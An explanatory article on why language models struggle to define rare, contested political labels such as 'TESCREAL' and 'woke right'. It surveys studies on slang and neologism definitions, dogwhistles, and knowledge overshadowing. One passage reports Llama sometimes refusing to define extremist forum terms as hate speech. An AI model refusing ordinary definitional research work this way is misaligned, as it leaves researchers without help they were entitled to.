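# How language models handle contested political terms known mostly from polemical sources

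## What are these terms, and how does a language model come to know them?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. Developers train it on an enormous body of existing writing, which is the source of most of what it can report about the world. Many people now ask these models what they would once have looked up in a dictionary or an encyclopedia. Some of their questions are about political labels such as "socialist," "neoconservative" and "woke," which are words or phrases that assign people, groups or ideas to a political category.

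Many labels are also contested terms, in that people disagree for political reasons about what they mean or whom they fit. A model can usually handle this disagreement because, as with "socialist", many people have written about the term from many viewpoints. Models have trouble when little has been written about a label, what exists is recent, and most of it comes from polemical sources, which are texts written mainly to attack or defend the thing they describe. These sources may come from one camp or from two opposing camps.

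"Democracy" is contested too, but people have argued over it for centuries in constitutions, textbooks, party programs and survey research, and the training text of any large model contains every major position many times over. The philosopher W. B. Gallie tried to explain in "Essentially Contested Concepts" (1956) why such disputes do not end. On Gallie's account, such a concept credits somebody with a valued achievement. The achievement has several parts, which people can reasonably weigh differently, and changing circumstances keep altering what counts as doing it well. Each side knows that others use the word differently and defends its own use against theirs. Gallie added that the rivals all look back to a common exemplar, and that their competition may plausibly develop its achievement further. "Democracy" meets these conditions, but a hostile label such as "woke right" mostly fails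 the first, since almost nobody competes to be its truest member. People instead dispute whether the label names anything, and whether fair-minded people should use it at all.

### TESCREAL

"TESCREAL" is an acronym for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The first four are overlapping hopes for a future with re-engineered humans, superhuman machines and settlements in space. Rationalism is a community that tries to improve people's reasoning. Effective altruism is a community that tries to do the most good with the resources it has. Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future should weigh heavily in present choices.

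The philosopher Émile P. Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru introduced the acronym in 2023. Torres explained in Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* (June 2023) that they had proposed it while writing a paper with Gebru, to avoid repeating seven long words. In that paper, published in the journal First Monday in 2024, Torres and Gebru argue that the seven ideologies form one bundle with roots in eugenics, and that this bundle drives the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine with the full range of human mental abilities. Torres used to publish alongside well-known transhumanists and now calls themself an "ardent apostate," according to Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026).

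It isn't entirely clear who counts as a "TESCREAList." Early in the Truthdig article, Torres defines the word as someone who endorses most or all of the bundle, but later applies it to anyone "linked to more than one" of the ideologies, which is a much weaker condition. Torres's examples include Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, and Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, a company trying to build AGI. Torres also includes effective accelerationism, a later movement for fast and unregulated AI development, although it has no letter in the acronym.

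"TESCREAL" is an outsider label, meaning that most people who use it apply it to others. There is at least one exception. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had "TESCREAList" in his Twitter profile for a while. But people in these groups usually describe themselves with one of the terms inside the acronym, such as "effective altruist" or "rationalist."

In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, one of the fuller replies, the rationalist writer Ozy Brennan grants that the label refers to something real. Yudkowsky and Andreessen disagree about almost everything to do with AI, yet both assume that human minds are not special and that the future will get very strange very soon. An outsider who has never heard of transhumanism may need a word for those shared assumptions, much as a medieval peasant would need the term "liberal democracy" to make sense of Republicans and Democrats. Brennan objects that Torres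 treats the premises of a conversation as the beliefs of everyone in it, when plenty of effective altruists worry about AI without accepting transhumanism. This objection seems right, though limited, and Torres's looser definition makes the error easy to make.

The philosopher Seth Lazar told Religion News Service that the framework is "highly polemical" and leaves out much of the history of AI. Torres answered that polemic is "in the eye of the beholder" and that a dangerous movement is worth being upset about.

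Text that comes from neither side is scarce, and some text that looks neutral is not. Torres wrote *TESCREAL*, the Oxford Research Encyclopedia's entry on the term. The summary's first sentence attributes its claims to Gebru and Torres, but the rest presents the movement as a fact, with a starting date and historical roots. A reader who knows who wrote the entry can allow for that, but a model trained on a copy without the byline has much less information to help it do so.

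### From "woke" to "woke right"

"Woke" appears in far too much text to belong to the class, but its history explains the next example. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How the right stole ‘woke’ and turned it into a derisive insult* (2021) traces the word at least to a 1938 song by Lead Belly and to African American usage, where it meant alert to racial and social injustice. By the summer of 2021, the conservative commentator Tomi Lahren and the liberal comedian Bill Maher were both sneering at the "woke" Olympics.

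In *The politics of language*, Bleich, AlZubaidy and colleagues (2025) use the term "politicized pejoration" for this sort of change, in which ideological actors alter the meaning of an existing word to damage their opponents. They tracked "woke" from 2010 through 2022 in mainstream media, on Twitter and in Google searches, using computer text analysis and close reading of news stories. In their account, the political right took a word that encouraged people to stay aware and used it to name what it saw as the left's hypersensitivity and oppressive tendencies. They studied how people used a common word, so only the mechanism carries over to rare labels. If anything, it should work faster there, because a few energetic writers can make up most of a rare label's users.

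"Woke right" looks like a case of that. Its best-known promoter is James Lindsay, a mathematician and commentator who became known for attacking left-wing academic theory. Blaze News' *'Woke right' smear weaponized by liberal interlopers against MAGA conservatives, populists* credits Lindsay with coining the phrase, but also reports that it had been around for at least six years. The introduction to a podcast episode on Lindsay's own site, New Discourses' *What is the Woke Right?* (2024), says only that "Some have called it the 'Woke Right.'" Chronicles' *Why the Woke Right Crusade Failed* dates Lindsay's first use to a post of April 17, 2021: "This thread will piss the Woke right off." The thread was about communism, and "right" almost certainly modifies "off", meaning that Lindsay expected the thread to annoy woke people a lot. If so, the date rests on a misreading, and a model that learns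 the history of the phrase from that article will learn the mistake too.

The phrase "woke right" has also meant nearly the opposite of what it means now. Doyle (2024), in *What is “the woke right”?*, recalls that Kathy Barnette, a Republican Senate candidate in Pennsylvania, used it in May 2022 for opponents who were too progressive. Later that year the Republican congressman Dan Crenshaw used it for disaffected liberals who had joined the right mostly to shout at the other side. In the sense that spread in 2024, it refers to people on the right who think and behave like the woke left, in that they see their own group (whites, Christians, men) as the victim of a hidden power and organize around that grievance.

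Even Lindsay's definition changed. Blaze News collected several versions from the last months of 2024, including a romantic attachment to authority and tradition, a habit of calling whatever one wants to control "Jewish or neocon," and a belief that one's identity group must band together and take power. Lindsay then told the outlet that the phrase means "using critical theories or Marxian analysis for right-wing or anti-Left causes," and that it does not apply to most conservatives. Blaze Media is one of Lindsay's targets and has every reason to make the definitions look chaotic, but the quotations are Lindsay's own.

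The label "woke right" has been applied to many targets. Lindsay called national conservatism, a movement that the philosopher Yoram Hazony helps lead, "the Woke Right final boss." In a dispute over visas for skilled foreign workers, Republicans who favored the visas applied the label to Steve Bannon and others who wanted tighter borders, according to The New York Sun's *Who or What Is the ‘Woke Right’*. Lindsay also applied it to the sandwich chain Arby's over a joke about absent fathers, and later apologized.

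People called "woke right" mostly deny that the phrase has any content. American Reformer's *Woke Right?* calls it an empty catch phrase, though the magazine had a grievance against Lindsay, who had tricked it into publishing doctored passages of *The Communist Manifesto*. Hazony objects, more interestingly, that the label leaves no legitimate position between liberals and fascists. But not everyone on the right rejects it. Seth Dillon, who runs the satirical site the Babylon Bee and campaigned for Donald Trump, offers seven questions for identifying the woke right, such as whether a person thinks an identity group secretly controls everything. Shenvi, in *The term woke right is less offensive than its ideas*, says that right-wing dissidents increasingly admit to borrowing from Marx, Gramsci and Foucault. Even the hostile Chronicles author concedes that the comparison fits an antisemitic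 fringe.

In "Persuasive Definitions" (1938), the philosopher Charles Stevenson separated a word's descriptive meaning, what it picks out, from its emotive meaning, the approval or disapproval it carries. A persuasive definition changes the descriptive meaning but keeps the emotive meaning, so that people apply the same feeling to something new. Stevenson's example was "culture." Someone who admires imagination more than wide reading says that "true" culture is imaginative sensitivity, hoping that people will transfer their respect for the cultured to the imaginative. With "woke" in the 2010s, both kinds of meaning shifted. "Woke right" is closer to Stevenson's pattern, because by 2024 conservatives already despised the word, and the new phrase directed their contempt at other conservatives. Hazony told Blaze News much the same thing, saying that the term humiliates people by turning their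 own word on them. A persuasive definition can still pick out a real group, so none of this settles whether the definition is a good one.

### How the text becomes an answer

A model takes in this material in stages, and each of them can affect the definition that a user eventually reads.

The first is pre-training. Software cuts the training text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training then adjusts billions of internal numbers so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. In symbols, it reduces the sum of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) over the whole text, where xₜ is the token at position t. This formula doesn't measure truth or fairness. Developers do filter and reweight their data, but otherwise a definition repeated in fifty hostile articles influences the model more than one the group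 itself published once. "TESCREAL" is opaque, so a model that has rarely seen it has little basis for guessing what it means. "Woke right" consists of two very common words, and what the model has learned about each word can override the little it has learned about the phrase (researchers call this knowledge overshadowing).

In post-training, developers train the model further on sample conversations and on grades that people or other models give to its answers. This stage strongly influences how the model answers, including whether it says "critics say," mentions that the people described reject the label, or admits ignorance. It can also teach the model facts, but the model is unlikely to learn a rare label this way unless someone thought to include it.

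A model's answers about these terms also depend on its knowledge cutoff, the date after which its training data contains little or nothing. Training data that ended in the summer of 2022 would not include "TESCREAL", and Barnette's would be one of the few senses of "woke right" in it. With a cutoff in the summer of 2023, the data would include Torres's account of TESCREAL but neither the published paper nor Brennan's reply, which came a year later. Only a cutoff in 2025 or later would cover the main exchanges over both terms. Two models of the same quality can therefore give different answers to the same question, and each answer may be a fair summary of that model's training data.

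Retrieval is supposed to get around this. When the user asks a question, the system runs a search and adds the pages it finds to the model's input before the model answers. This helps the model give up-to-date information but does less about one-sidedness, because a search can return only what people have written. On some topics, called data voids, that is a small number of mostly poor or partisan pages.

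### Four failures

The simplest failure is not knowing the term. With "woke right" this may be hard to notice, because a model can guess a plausible meaning from the two words, such as Republicans with progressive views. Barnette would have accepted that definition, but hardly anyone who uses the phrase today would.

A model may instead have learned a term but confuse it with a related one. This error, called entity conflation, gives one person, group or idea the properties of another. For example, an answer might treat every effective altruist as a transhumanist, or treat "woke right" as another name for the alt-right, the white nationalist movement of the 2010s. Sources sometimes add to the confusion. Blaze News reports that Lindsay himself hinted that "alt-right" was a near equivalent.

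Inherited framing is a slant that an answer picks up from the training texts, and it can be present even when every name and date is right. A model that defines TESCREAL as a eugenic movement, without mentioning who says so, repeats the conclusion of the people who coined the term. One that defines "woke right" as a smear repeats the conclusion of the people Lindsay attacks.

The last failure is misplaced confidence. A model is well calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right. There is reason to expect poor calibration on these labels, because a model can write just as fluently when the evidence is thin. It can repeat one of Lindsay's definitions from 2024 in the same tone it would use to explain photosynthesis, and a user who has never seen the phrase can't tell from the tone that the definition is less well supported.

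## How well do models define new, rare and in-group political terms?

Slang offers the closest evidence on whether a model knows such terms at all. Groups coin it for their own use and outsiders struggle to follow it, but specialists can say whether a definition is right. In *IYKYK*, De Kock, Talat and colleagues (2025) collected 19.4 million posts from two extremist forums: Incels, where self-described "involuntary celibates" blame women for their lack of sexual partners, and Stormfront, which is white supremacist. They asked Llama 3.3, an open model Meta released in December 2024, to define words that mark a writer as a member of either community.

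For each forum, the model defined 300 words under four kinds of prompt (the text a user gives a model), for a total of 2,400 definitions. In the simplest prompt, the researchers told the model only that the word came from an online conversation and was in-group language. In the next, they also named the forum and described it, for example as "an online anti-women community." The last two added either one or ten posts that used the word. Sociologists who specialize in these groups' rhetoric marked each definition as correct, partially correct or incorrect.

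The share of incel terms defined correctly rose from 44.7% with the most basic prompt to 90.3% with ten posts. Stormfront's terms were harder to define, with 73.5% correct with ten posts, and most of the gain came from the first post. Only one expert judged each forum's terms, so differences of a few points mean little, but the doubling for incel terms is far larger than that.

Even the barest prompt hinted that the word had a special meaning for some group. Earlier work on coded political language suggests that such hints matter a lot. In *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns*, Mendelsohn, Le Bras and colleagues (2023) studied dogwhistles, which are expressions that sound innocent to most listeners but carry a second, often hateful meaning for an in-group, as "cosmopolitan" can for "Jewish." They collected 340 of these and graded 5,760 answers from GPT-3, a predecessor of the models behind ChatGPT.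 With no hint, 8.5% of the answers contained the covert meaning. This rose to 43.7% when the prompt explained what a dogwhistle is, and to 54.3% when it also asked what the word "secretly" means. So GPT-3 missed some meanings it could have given if the prompt had made clear what kind of answer was wanted. GPT-3 is very old now, and current models probably need less help, but a user who sees an unfamiliar label and just asks "what does this mean?" gives no hint at all.

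### Newer models and newer words

The models in the forum study date from around 2024. In 2026, researchers published several benchmarks (standardized tests) that gave later models the same kind of task, using new Korean and Chinese words.

Kim, Jeon and Lee (2026), in *KoAGE*, dated 4,271 new Korean words by their earliest known use, so for each of 21 models they could compare words from before its knowledge cutoff with words from after it. The models wrote one-sentence definitions, first from the word alone and then with one real sentence that used it. Another company's model graded the definitions against a reference, and only a full match counted as correct. "Don't know" counted as wrong, so the scores don't separate admissions of ignorance from incorrect definitions.

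| Model (knowledge cutoff) | Older words, word alone | Older words, with a sentence | Newer words, word alone | Newer words, with a sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (October 2023) | 22.1% | 45.2% | 7.1% | 31.6% |
| GPT-5 (September 2024) | 51.2% | 70.9% | 21.2% | 49.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash (January 2025) | 64.9% | 71.9% | 25.8% | 51.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (January 2026) | 40.8% | 62.2% | 11.2% | 41.8% |
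| GPT-5.6 sol (February 2026) | 57.5% | 70.0% | 19.5% | 41.5% |
| Average of 13 proprietary models | 34.7% | 51.7% | 11.1% | 31.2% |
| Average of 8 downloadable models | 11.1% | 31.4% | 1.1% | 15.3% |

Models have clearly improved since GPT-4o, mostly at defining words that already existed when their training data ended. Newer models still struggle with words coined near their own, later cutoffs. Kim and colleagues followed five models year by year and found that each could define only 13 to 30% of the words that first appeared in its own cutoff year. This makes sense because people keep writing about a word for years after it is coined. The models were better at defining words that appeared more often in the researchers' own text collection, and they defined older words better than newer ones with the same number of mentions. A recent, rarely used political label is therefore at a disadvantage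 on both counts.

When models did define a word that appeared after their training cutoff, they had usually worked out its meaning from its parts. The proprietary models defined 19.5% of the words whose form revealed their meaning, but only 1.9% of those whose form did not. "TESCREAL" is like the second group, because its form doesn't reveal its meaning.

Web search raised GPT-5.6 sol's accuracy from 23% to 70% on 53 words from after its training cutoff. But for most of these words, the search results don't come from two opposing sides.

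*KoNeoBench* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 1,785 words from Korean newspapers, with a separate Gemini model grading their definitions out of ten. GPT-5.4 scored highest, with 7.49 from the word alone and 8.69 with an example sentence. The nine models averaged 5.93 and 7.18. These scores look better than the *KoAGE* results, but the scale gives points for fluency and partly right answers, and a human lexicographer marked GPT-5.4 slightly lower than Gemini did. The word list includes some political terms, such as "Abenomask," a mocking name for the cloth masks that Prime Minister Shinzo Abe's government sent to Japanese households. It leaves out expressions that only particular groups use and old words with new meanings, so it would exclude most incel slang, as well as "woke."

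A Chinese benchmark, *CNeo-Bench*, does include old words with new meanings. Zhao, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 4,759 expressions after screening out sensitive and harmful ones. The best model, Kimi-K2.5, defined 67.7% correctly, and GPT-5.1 defined 50.9%. On the 850 old words with new senses, GPT-5.1 scored 54.9%, but when shown four sentences containing the same word, it picked the one that used the new sense 96.5% of the time. Kim and colleagues found a similar gap: when proprietary models had failed to define a word, they could still choose it correctly to fill a blank in 85.9% of cases. Judging a model by how naturally it uses a label is therefore risky, because a model can put "woke right" into a plausible sentence without being able to explain it.

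These percentages probably don't carry over to English political labels. Most models are trained on much more English than Korean, and the researchers ran them with reasoning switched off or set low, so a user today may well get better answers. The pattern is more likely to hold, because terms that are new, rare or opaque in form should be harder to define in any language.

### How the definitions go wrong

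De Kock and colleagues give examples of errors but don't count each kind. Together with the Korean results, the examples suggest four main kinds of error, most of which have obvious counterparts among contested labels.

Models sometimes misread a word by taking its parts literally. On the incel forum, "-cel" turns a trait into a type of person, so a "tallcel" is a tall incel. Llama sometimes took the ending to mean that the person excels at something. Guessing that "woke right" means progressive Republicans is the same mistake. About 40% of the incel words contained one of seven recurring pieces, such as "maxx," "pill" or "cel." The models recognized these words as incel language more easily than the rest, but Llama was not much better at defining them.

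Models can also mistakenly choose the more common meaning of an ambiguous word. "Fob" can be an insult for immigrants or a thing on a key ring, and with little context Llama often got words like this wrong, although every prompt pointed toward the in-group meaning. Examples usually help, but they can also mislead a model. "Apache" refers to a transphobic joke about identifying as an attack helicopter, but all ten posts that the researchers supplied for it were about real helicopters. A word's meaning can also change from one post to the next. "Soy" is usually a food but can mock someone as liberal and therefore weak. *Silent Signals, Loud Impact* (2024) presents a large dataset for training models to tell such uses apart.

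Models sometimes guess at what an acronym means. One Stormfront post ended with "KLASP," a Ku Klux Klan sign-off that stands for "Klannish Loyalty a Sacred Principle." Llama expanded it as "Keep Loyalty And Safety Paramount." Llama also took "going ER" in an incel post to mean extreme distress or rage. ER stands for Elliot Rodger, who committed a mass murder, and the phrase means committing mass murder against women. Sometimes a model doesn't notice that a term contains an acronym. Kim and colleagues report that models took the Korean for "TACO trade" to be about tacos. TACO stands for "Trump Always Chickens Out," a jibe about his tariff threats that became a name for betting that markets will recover when he retreats.

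The last kind is refusal. In a few cases Llama replied that a term was hate speech and unsuitable for discussion. This happened mainly with the most basic prompt, which did not mention research on extremism. Refusal seems unlikely for "TESCREAL," though a model might refuse to define a label that is also used as a slur.

Examples help more with slang than with acronyms because the surrounding words can reveal more about what slang means. A forum user who writes that you should "gymcel" to improve your looks and health has more or less explained the word, and Llama got that sentence right. Ten posts that end in "KLASP" show that it is a way of signing off but not what the letters stand for, so the model must either have seen the expansion before or make one up. De Kock and colleagues suggest that this may explain Stormfront's lower scores, and the Korean results mostly support the idea. Among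 words from before the cutoff, abbreviations were the hardest type for proprietary models, at 23.1% from the word alone. Adding one sentence raised that to 41.3%, still the lowest of any type. A sentence can help because a definition can describe what an abbreviation refers to without spelling it out, which is harder. When Lee and colleagues asked models to recover the source words behind 396 abbreviations and blends, GPT-5.4, again the best, scored 50 out of 100 on a measure that penalizes both missed words and wrong guesses.

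If a model has seen only a complaint that TESCREALists run Silicon Valley, it could infer that they are some sort of technology enthusiast, but not that cosmism is one of the seven ideologies "TESCREAL" stands for. Most articles about the term list all seven, so a model trained on even one of those articles has the information it needs to define the term.

### Learning about a group from outsiders

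Developers commonly remove toxic text before pre-training to stop their models reproducing it. De Kock and colleagues argue that this also makes models worse at understanding extremists. A filter that looks for slurs and threats will discard much of a forum like Stormfront, but will probably keep a newspaper feature about the forum or a watchdog's glossary of its slang. The model then learns the group's words mostly from people who oppose the group. The study's own expansion of "KLASP" comes from one such opponent, the Anti-Defamation League, which campaigns against antisemitism.

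The researchers did not test this by training one model with the forums and another without them. The closest they came was giving a smaller model extra training on the forum posts, which raised its English score for judging how radical a text is by up to 5.2 points. This shows that the posts contain something useful, but not that filtering had removed it, or how much extremist text remains in real training data.

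The dogwhistle results also fit the idea. GPT-3 gave the covert meaning in 56.0% of its answers about terms from formal politics, such as "family values," and in 29.4% of those about online terms, such as "cuckservative." Journalists and scholars have written at length about what politicians really mean by "family values," but far fewer outsiders have explained forum slang, at least in the text GPT-3 learned from.

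Lerner and Yvon (2026), in *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties*, measured how predictable parties' own words were to ten models. Their main measure was perplexity, which builds on the quantity that pre-training reduces and is higher for less expected text. For a text t of L tokens, it is 2^(−(1/L) log₂ P(t)), where P(t) is the probability the model gives the whole text. In party programs, nationalist and radical-right parties were the least predictable family for every model, while social democrats were the most predictable or close to it. In Portugal, for example, the largest model needed an average of 141 bits to encode a text from the program of Chega, a far-right party founded in 2019, against 117 for a Socialist text matched for length. Results for the chat versions of the models closely tracked those for the versions that had only been through pre-training,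 which suggests that the difference arises in pre-training.

This result would be expected if models had been trained on less text by nationalist parties and more text about them by others. But it doesn't test definitions, and a party that writes oddly would be hard to predict even for a model trained on everything it published.

Toxicity filters probably matter little for "TESCREAL" and "woke right," since they rarely flag magazine polemics. Outsiders dominate in these cases because they write most of the text containing the labels.

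### Knowing a meaning and knowing that people dispute it

All of the definition tests grade an answer against a single accepted meaning. This works well for "roping," because incels and the people who study them agree that it refers to suicide. For a contested label, whoever chooses the reference answer has to take a side. If a benchmark used Lindsay's account of "woke right," a model that stated it as plain fact would get full marks, and one that added Hazony's objection would get no more. Under the *KoAGE* rules, an answer with the right general subject but the wrong scope earns only partial credit. Torres, who helped coin "TESCREAList," has given two definitions of it that differ in scope, so an answer that matched one could get only partial credit if the other were the reference.

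Groups that use code words seldom publish definitions of them, so Mendelsohn and colleagues built their glossary of dogwhistles from academic studies, news coverage, blogs and wikis, including RationalWiki pages titled "Alt-right glossary" and "TERF glossary" ("TERF" is itself an outsider label, for feminists whom critics regard as hostile to trans people). The entry for "sex-based rights" gives the in-group meaning as "Trans people threaten cis women's rights" and takes its explanation from a blog post by a critic of those who use the phrase. Its example is a tweet by J. K. Rowling, who would be unlikely to define the phrase that way. The critic may be right about what the phrase does in practice, but a model got credit on this item for repeating one side's account and could get no extra credit for reporting the disagreement.

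Slang also differs from outsider labels in who uses it. People who write "looksmaxx" belong to the group the word comes from, so ten of their posts show how insiders talk. Most people who write "TESCREAL", however, are critics of those it describes. Ten of their posts would probably improve a model's definition as much as the incel posts did, but the model would be giving the critics' definition.

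A correct definition can leave out much of what a reader needs, even for uncontested slang. In *Reheat Nachos for Dinner?*, Ki, Hou and colleagues (2026) had 234 non-native speakers learn eight English slang words, such as "copium" and "delulu," and use them in messages to an imaginary friend. Some participants saw a dictionary-style definition from GPT-4.1, while others saw a longer explanation from the same model that covered tone, audience and connotations. Native speakers rated the messages, and the longer explanation brought the largest improvement over no help. The learners also tended to judge their own messages more favorably than the native speakers did. For "woke right," a fuller explanation would cover who uses the label against whom, which a one-sentence definition may leave out.

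## Why do models mix up one political label with another?

A model can confuse two labels even when its training data covered both. One cause is knowledge overshadowing, in which a common fact crowds out a rarer one that shares words with it. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*, found the effect by asking questions with two conditions. When they asked OLMo, a model with public training data, for outstanding Black scientists, its list included George Smith, who is white, and Daniel Tsui, who is Asian. Those answers met the condition "scientists" but not "Black." The researchers counted 15,204 mentions of Black scientists in the training data, so OLMo can't simply have lacked examples, but they counted 120,650 mentions of scientists who were not Black.

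### How a common phrase hides a rare one

In *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (2025), Zhang, Li and colleagues turned this into a formula. They start with two sets of training statements, one common and one rare, that share some words, X. The common statements also contain distinguishing words, a, and have the answer A, while the rare ones contain b and have the answer B. Overshadowing happens when a prompt contains X and b but the model answers A, as though b were missing.

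The questions "What does 'woke left' mean?" and "What does 'woke right' mean?" differ by one word, but the answer to the first describes progressives, while the answer to the second describes people on the right who organize around a group grievance. "Woke" usually appears without "right" and refers to the left, so the word "right" has to outweigh most of what the model has learned about "woke."

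Zhang and colleagues measure the effect with a relative hallucination rate, R:

R = HR / RR, where HR = p(A | X with b) and RR = p(A | X with a)

The recall rate (RR) is how often the model gives the common answer when that answer is correct. The hallucination rate (HR) is how often it gives the common answer to the rare question. R is HR divided by RR, which adjusts for models that never learned the common answer properly. R is 0 if the model never gives the common answer to the rare question, and 1 if b makes no difference.

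They relate R to three quantities. Relative popularity, P, is the number of common statements divided by the number of rare ones. Relative length, L, is the length of the shared and distinguishing words together, divided by the length of the distinguishing words. In "What does woke right mean?" four words are shared and one distinguishes, so L is 5 (the researchers count tokens, but the idea is the same). Model size, S, is the number of parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. With the other two quantities held fixed, R rises in a straight line with the logarithm of each:

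R(P) = α log(P/P_c)  R(L) = β log(L/L_c)  R(S) = γ log(S/S_c)

The constants α, β and γ set how steep each line is, and P_c, L_c and S_c are the values at which R would be zero.

Suppose, for illustration, that α is 0.2, P_c is 1 and the logarithm is natural. If the training data has ten statements about the woke left for every one about the woke right, R is 0.2 × ln 10, or about 0.46. At a hundred to one, it is about 0.92. If the model describes the woke left correctly 95% of the time, it would give the left-wing meaning in about 44% of its answers about the woke right at ten to one, and about 87% at a hundred to one.

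With these invented constants, R reaches 1 at a ratio of about 148, and the line can't sensibly continue much beyond that. "Woke" is probably thousands of times as common as "woke right," so putting real counts into the formula is unlikely to give a usable error rate. The formula also allows only one competitor at a time, and "woke right" has at least two. If "right" is the shared word, the more common phrase is "alt-right," and the wrong answer is white nationalism instead of progressivism. "TESCREAL," by contrast, is a made-up string that shares no words with anything, so nothing should overshadow the name itself, although a model could still get a longer question containing it wrong.

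### What the experiments found

Zhang and colleagues trained models from scratch on sentences made of randomly chosen tokens so that they could control the quantities exactly. Real-world knowledge could not interfere, and every "fact" was true by construction. They raised P from 2 to 100 while holding the rest fixed, then did the same with L and with model size. In each case, R followed the logarithmic lines. So a model can produce falsehoods of this kind even when it is trained only on true statements.

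They then fine-tuned (further trained) existing models of 160 million to 13 billion parameters on artificial facts in ordinary English, covering dates, places, gender, negation, logic and arithmetic. One set had five invented events with the answer "Dubai" and one with the answer "Istanbul," and an overshadowed model would answer "Dubai" for all six. The lines fitted to the random-token models predicted the fine-tuned models' hallucination rates with an average relative error of 8.0%, which is about four percentage points when the true rate is 50%.

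This is good evidence that common patterns suppress rare ones in small, controlled datasets, but weaker evidence about political labels. Nothing about the invented events made Dubai or Istanbul a sensible answer, so the models could only memorize, whereas an article about the woke right usually gives plenty of clues to what the phrase means. The sample sets the researchers describe also have just one rare statement each. The formula treats a ratio of 100 to 1 the same as a ratio of 100,000 to 1,000, but the results may be quite different, because a thousand examples might be enough for a model to learn a phrase as a unit.

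The researchers did not fit the formula to leading models, whose training data is secret, but they collected some examples from them. DeepSeek-V3 named Kaplan, who wrote a famous paper on "scaling laws," as an author of a different paper with "Scaling Laws" in its title. When asked a short question about a dead cat in Schrödinger's box, GPT-4o correctly gave the cat no chance of being alive. It answered 50% when the researchers surrounded the word "dead" with a longer description of the experiment.

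Their remedy, CoDA, changes how a model picks its next token and needs no further training. It hides one word of the prompt at a time and checks whether the model's predictions change. If hiding a word makes little difference, the model was probably ignoring it. CoDA then scores each candidate token y by

log p(y | full prompt) − log p(y | prompt with the word hidden)

so that tokens which depend on the neglected word move up. Suppose a model begins its definition of "woke right" with "progressive" 60% of the time and "conservative" 20% of the time. With "right" hidden, the figures are 80% and 2%. Subtracting logarithms is the same as dividing, so "progressive" scores 0.60/0.80 = 0.75 and "conservative" scores 0.20/0.02 = 10, and the model now picks "conservative." (These numbers are invented too.)

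Zhang and colleagues compared CoDA with greedy decoding, which always takes the likeliest token, on two models of about 7 billion parameters, Llama 2 and Mistral. The largest gains were:

| Test | Model | Greedy | CoDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ending a well-known proverb with an unusual word, as instructed | Llama 2 | 28.8% | 41.9% |
| Answering from a text in which the usual answer has been swapped for another | Llama 2 | 8.5% | 26.8% |
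| The researchers' own random-token facts | Mistral | 21.6% | 49.5% |

Despite these large improvements, the models still failed more than half the time. CoDA also slightly lowered Llama 2's score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, from 42.7% to 41.2%. CoDA can only bring out what a model has already learned, so it wouldn't help with a label coined after the knowledge cutoff. Users of commercial chatbots can't apply it themselves, since it needs access to the model's token probabilities.

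### Names with two meanings

Sedova, Litschko and colleagues (2024) ran a more natural test in *To Know or Not To Know?*, using 49 ordinary names that each refer to both a company and something else, such as Apple, Amazon and Boeing. They first checked that six models could describe both meanings. Then they asked each model to sort the names into groups, which showed the meaning it defaulted to, and finally asked for a fact that applies to only one meaning, such as a founding year or a date of birth.

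The models picked the right meaning 85.4% of the time when they preferred that meaning and 74.5% when they preferred another. These figures rose to 99.0% and 85.1% when the question stated what type of thing it was about. Even so, when asked for the birth date of "a person Boeing," Mixtral replied that Boeing is not a person. The preferred meaning usually had more Wikipedia page views, which fits overshadowing, though page views are only a rough stand-in for training data.

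The models in that study are now well out of date, but a later test comes fairly close to repeating it. In *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?*, Pham, Kairouz and colleagues (2025) collected over 12,000 rare human names, such as "Albanir," that differ by one letter from the name of a place, organization, mineral, bacterium or syndrome. They put the names into short texts that could be about a person or a thing. Twelve models, including GPT-5, recognized these names as human 20 to 40% less often than popular first names. Later generations generally did better, but even the strongest models missed up to 20%.

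One structural reason for such mistakes, according to Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski's *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (2026), is that models learn from strings of characters, with no stable identifier to separate Munich the city from *Munich* the film. The researchers had OpenAI models build a database of 1.6 million entities, each with its own identifier and a short description. The system was right in 98 of 100 checked cases when it decided that two mentions of the same name meant the same thing, and in 91 when it decided that two different names did. This suggests that, once a model has descriptions to work with, false synonyms (such as "woke right" for "alt-right") are more of a risk than shared names.

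A model may also give only one meaning of a term when it could give several. *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) reports that larger, more capable models tend to find more of the valid answers to an ambiguous question. But in *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026), models that could identify a question as ambiguous when prompted to judge it almost always answered it directly when they weren't. Claude models produced clarifying questions most often, but for at most about 5% of ambiguous questions. A user who asks about "woke right" may therefore get one of its meanings with no hint that there are others.

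### Do larger models confuse things more?

Zhang and colleagues' most surprising claim is that overshadowing increases with model size. They suggest that larger models are better at finding general patterns and so more likely to treat a rare exception as an example of the common case.

Their own earlier results give only mixed support to the idea that larger models hallucinate more. In the random-token test from 2024, the best comparison is within the Pythia family, whose models differ mainly in size. The average hallucination rate was 77.3% for the smallest model, with 160 million parameters, and 82.1% for the largest, with 2.8 billion. At the highest imbalance, however, the smallest model had the higher rate, 95.8% compared with 92.7%. Llama 2 and Mistral averaged about 90%, but they differ from Pythia in much more than size.

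Outside these experiments, larger models are usually better with rare facts. In the study by Sedova and colleagues, the biggest models chose the right meaning about 90% of the time, compared with 78% for the worst small model. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for scholarly references on 24 topics and found that accuracy rose with model size and with how much scholars had written on the topic. The real papers that Llama 3.1 8B recalled had a median of 2,419 citations, while the 405-billion-parameter version recalled less-cited papers, with a median of 806. *KGHaluBench* (2026) reports that failures to recognize what a question was about fell from 54.75% in models of 8 to 32 billion parameters to 11.91% in larger proprietary models, but errors of detail fell much less.

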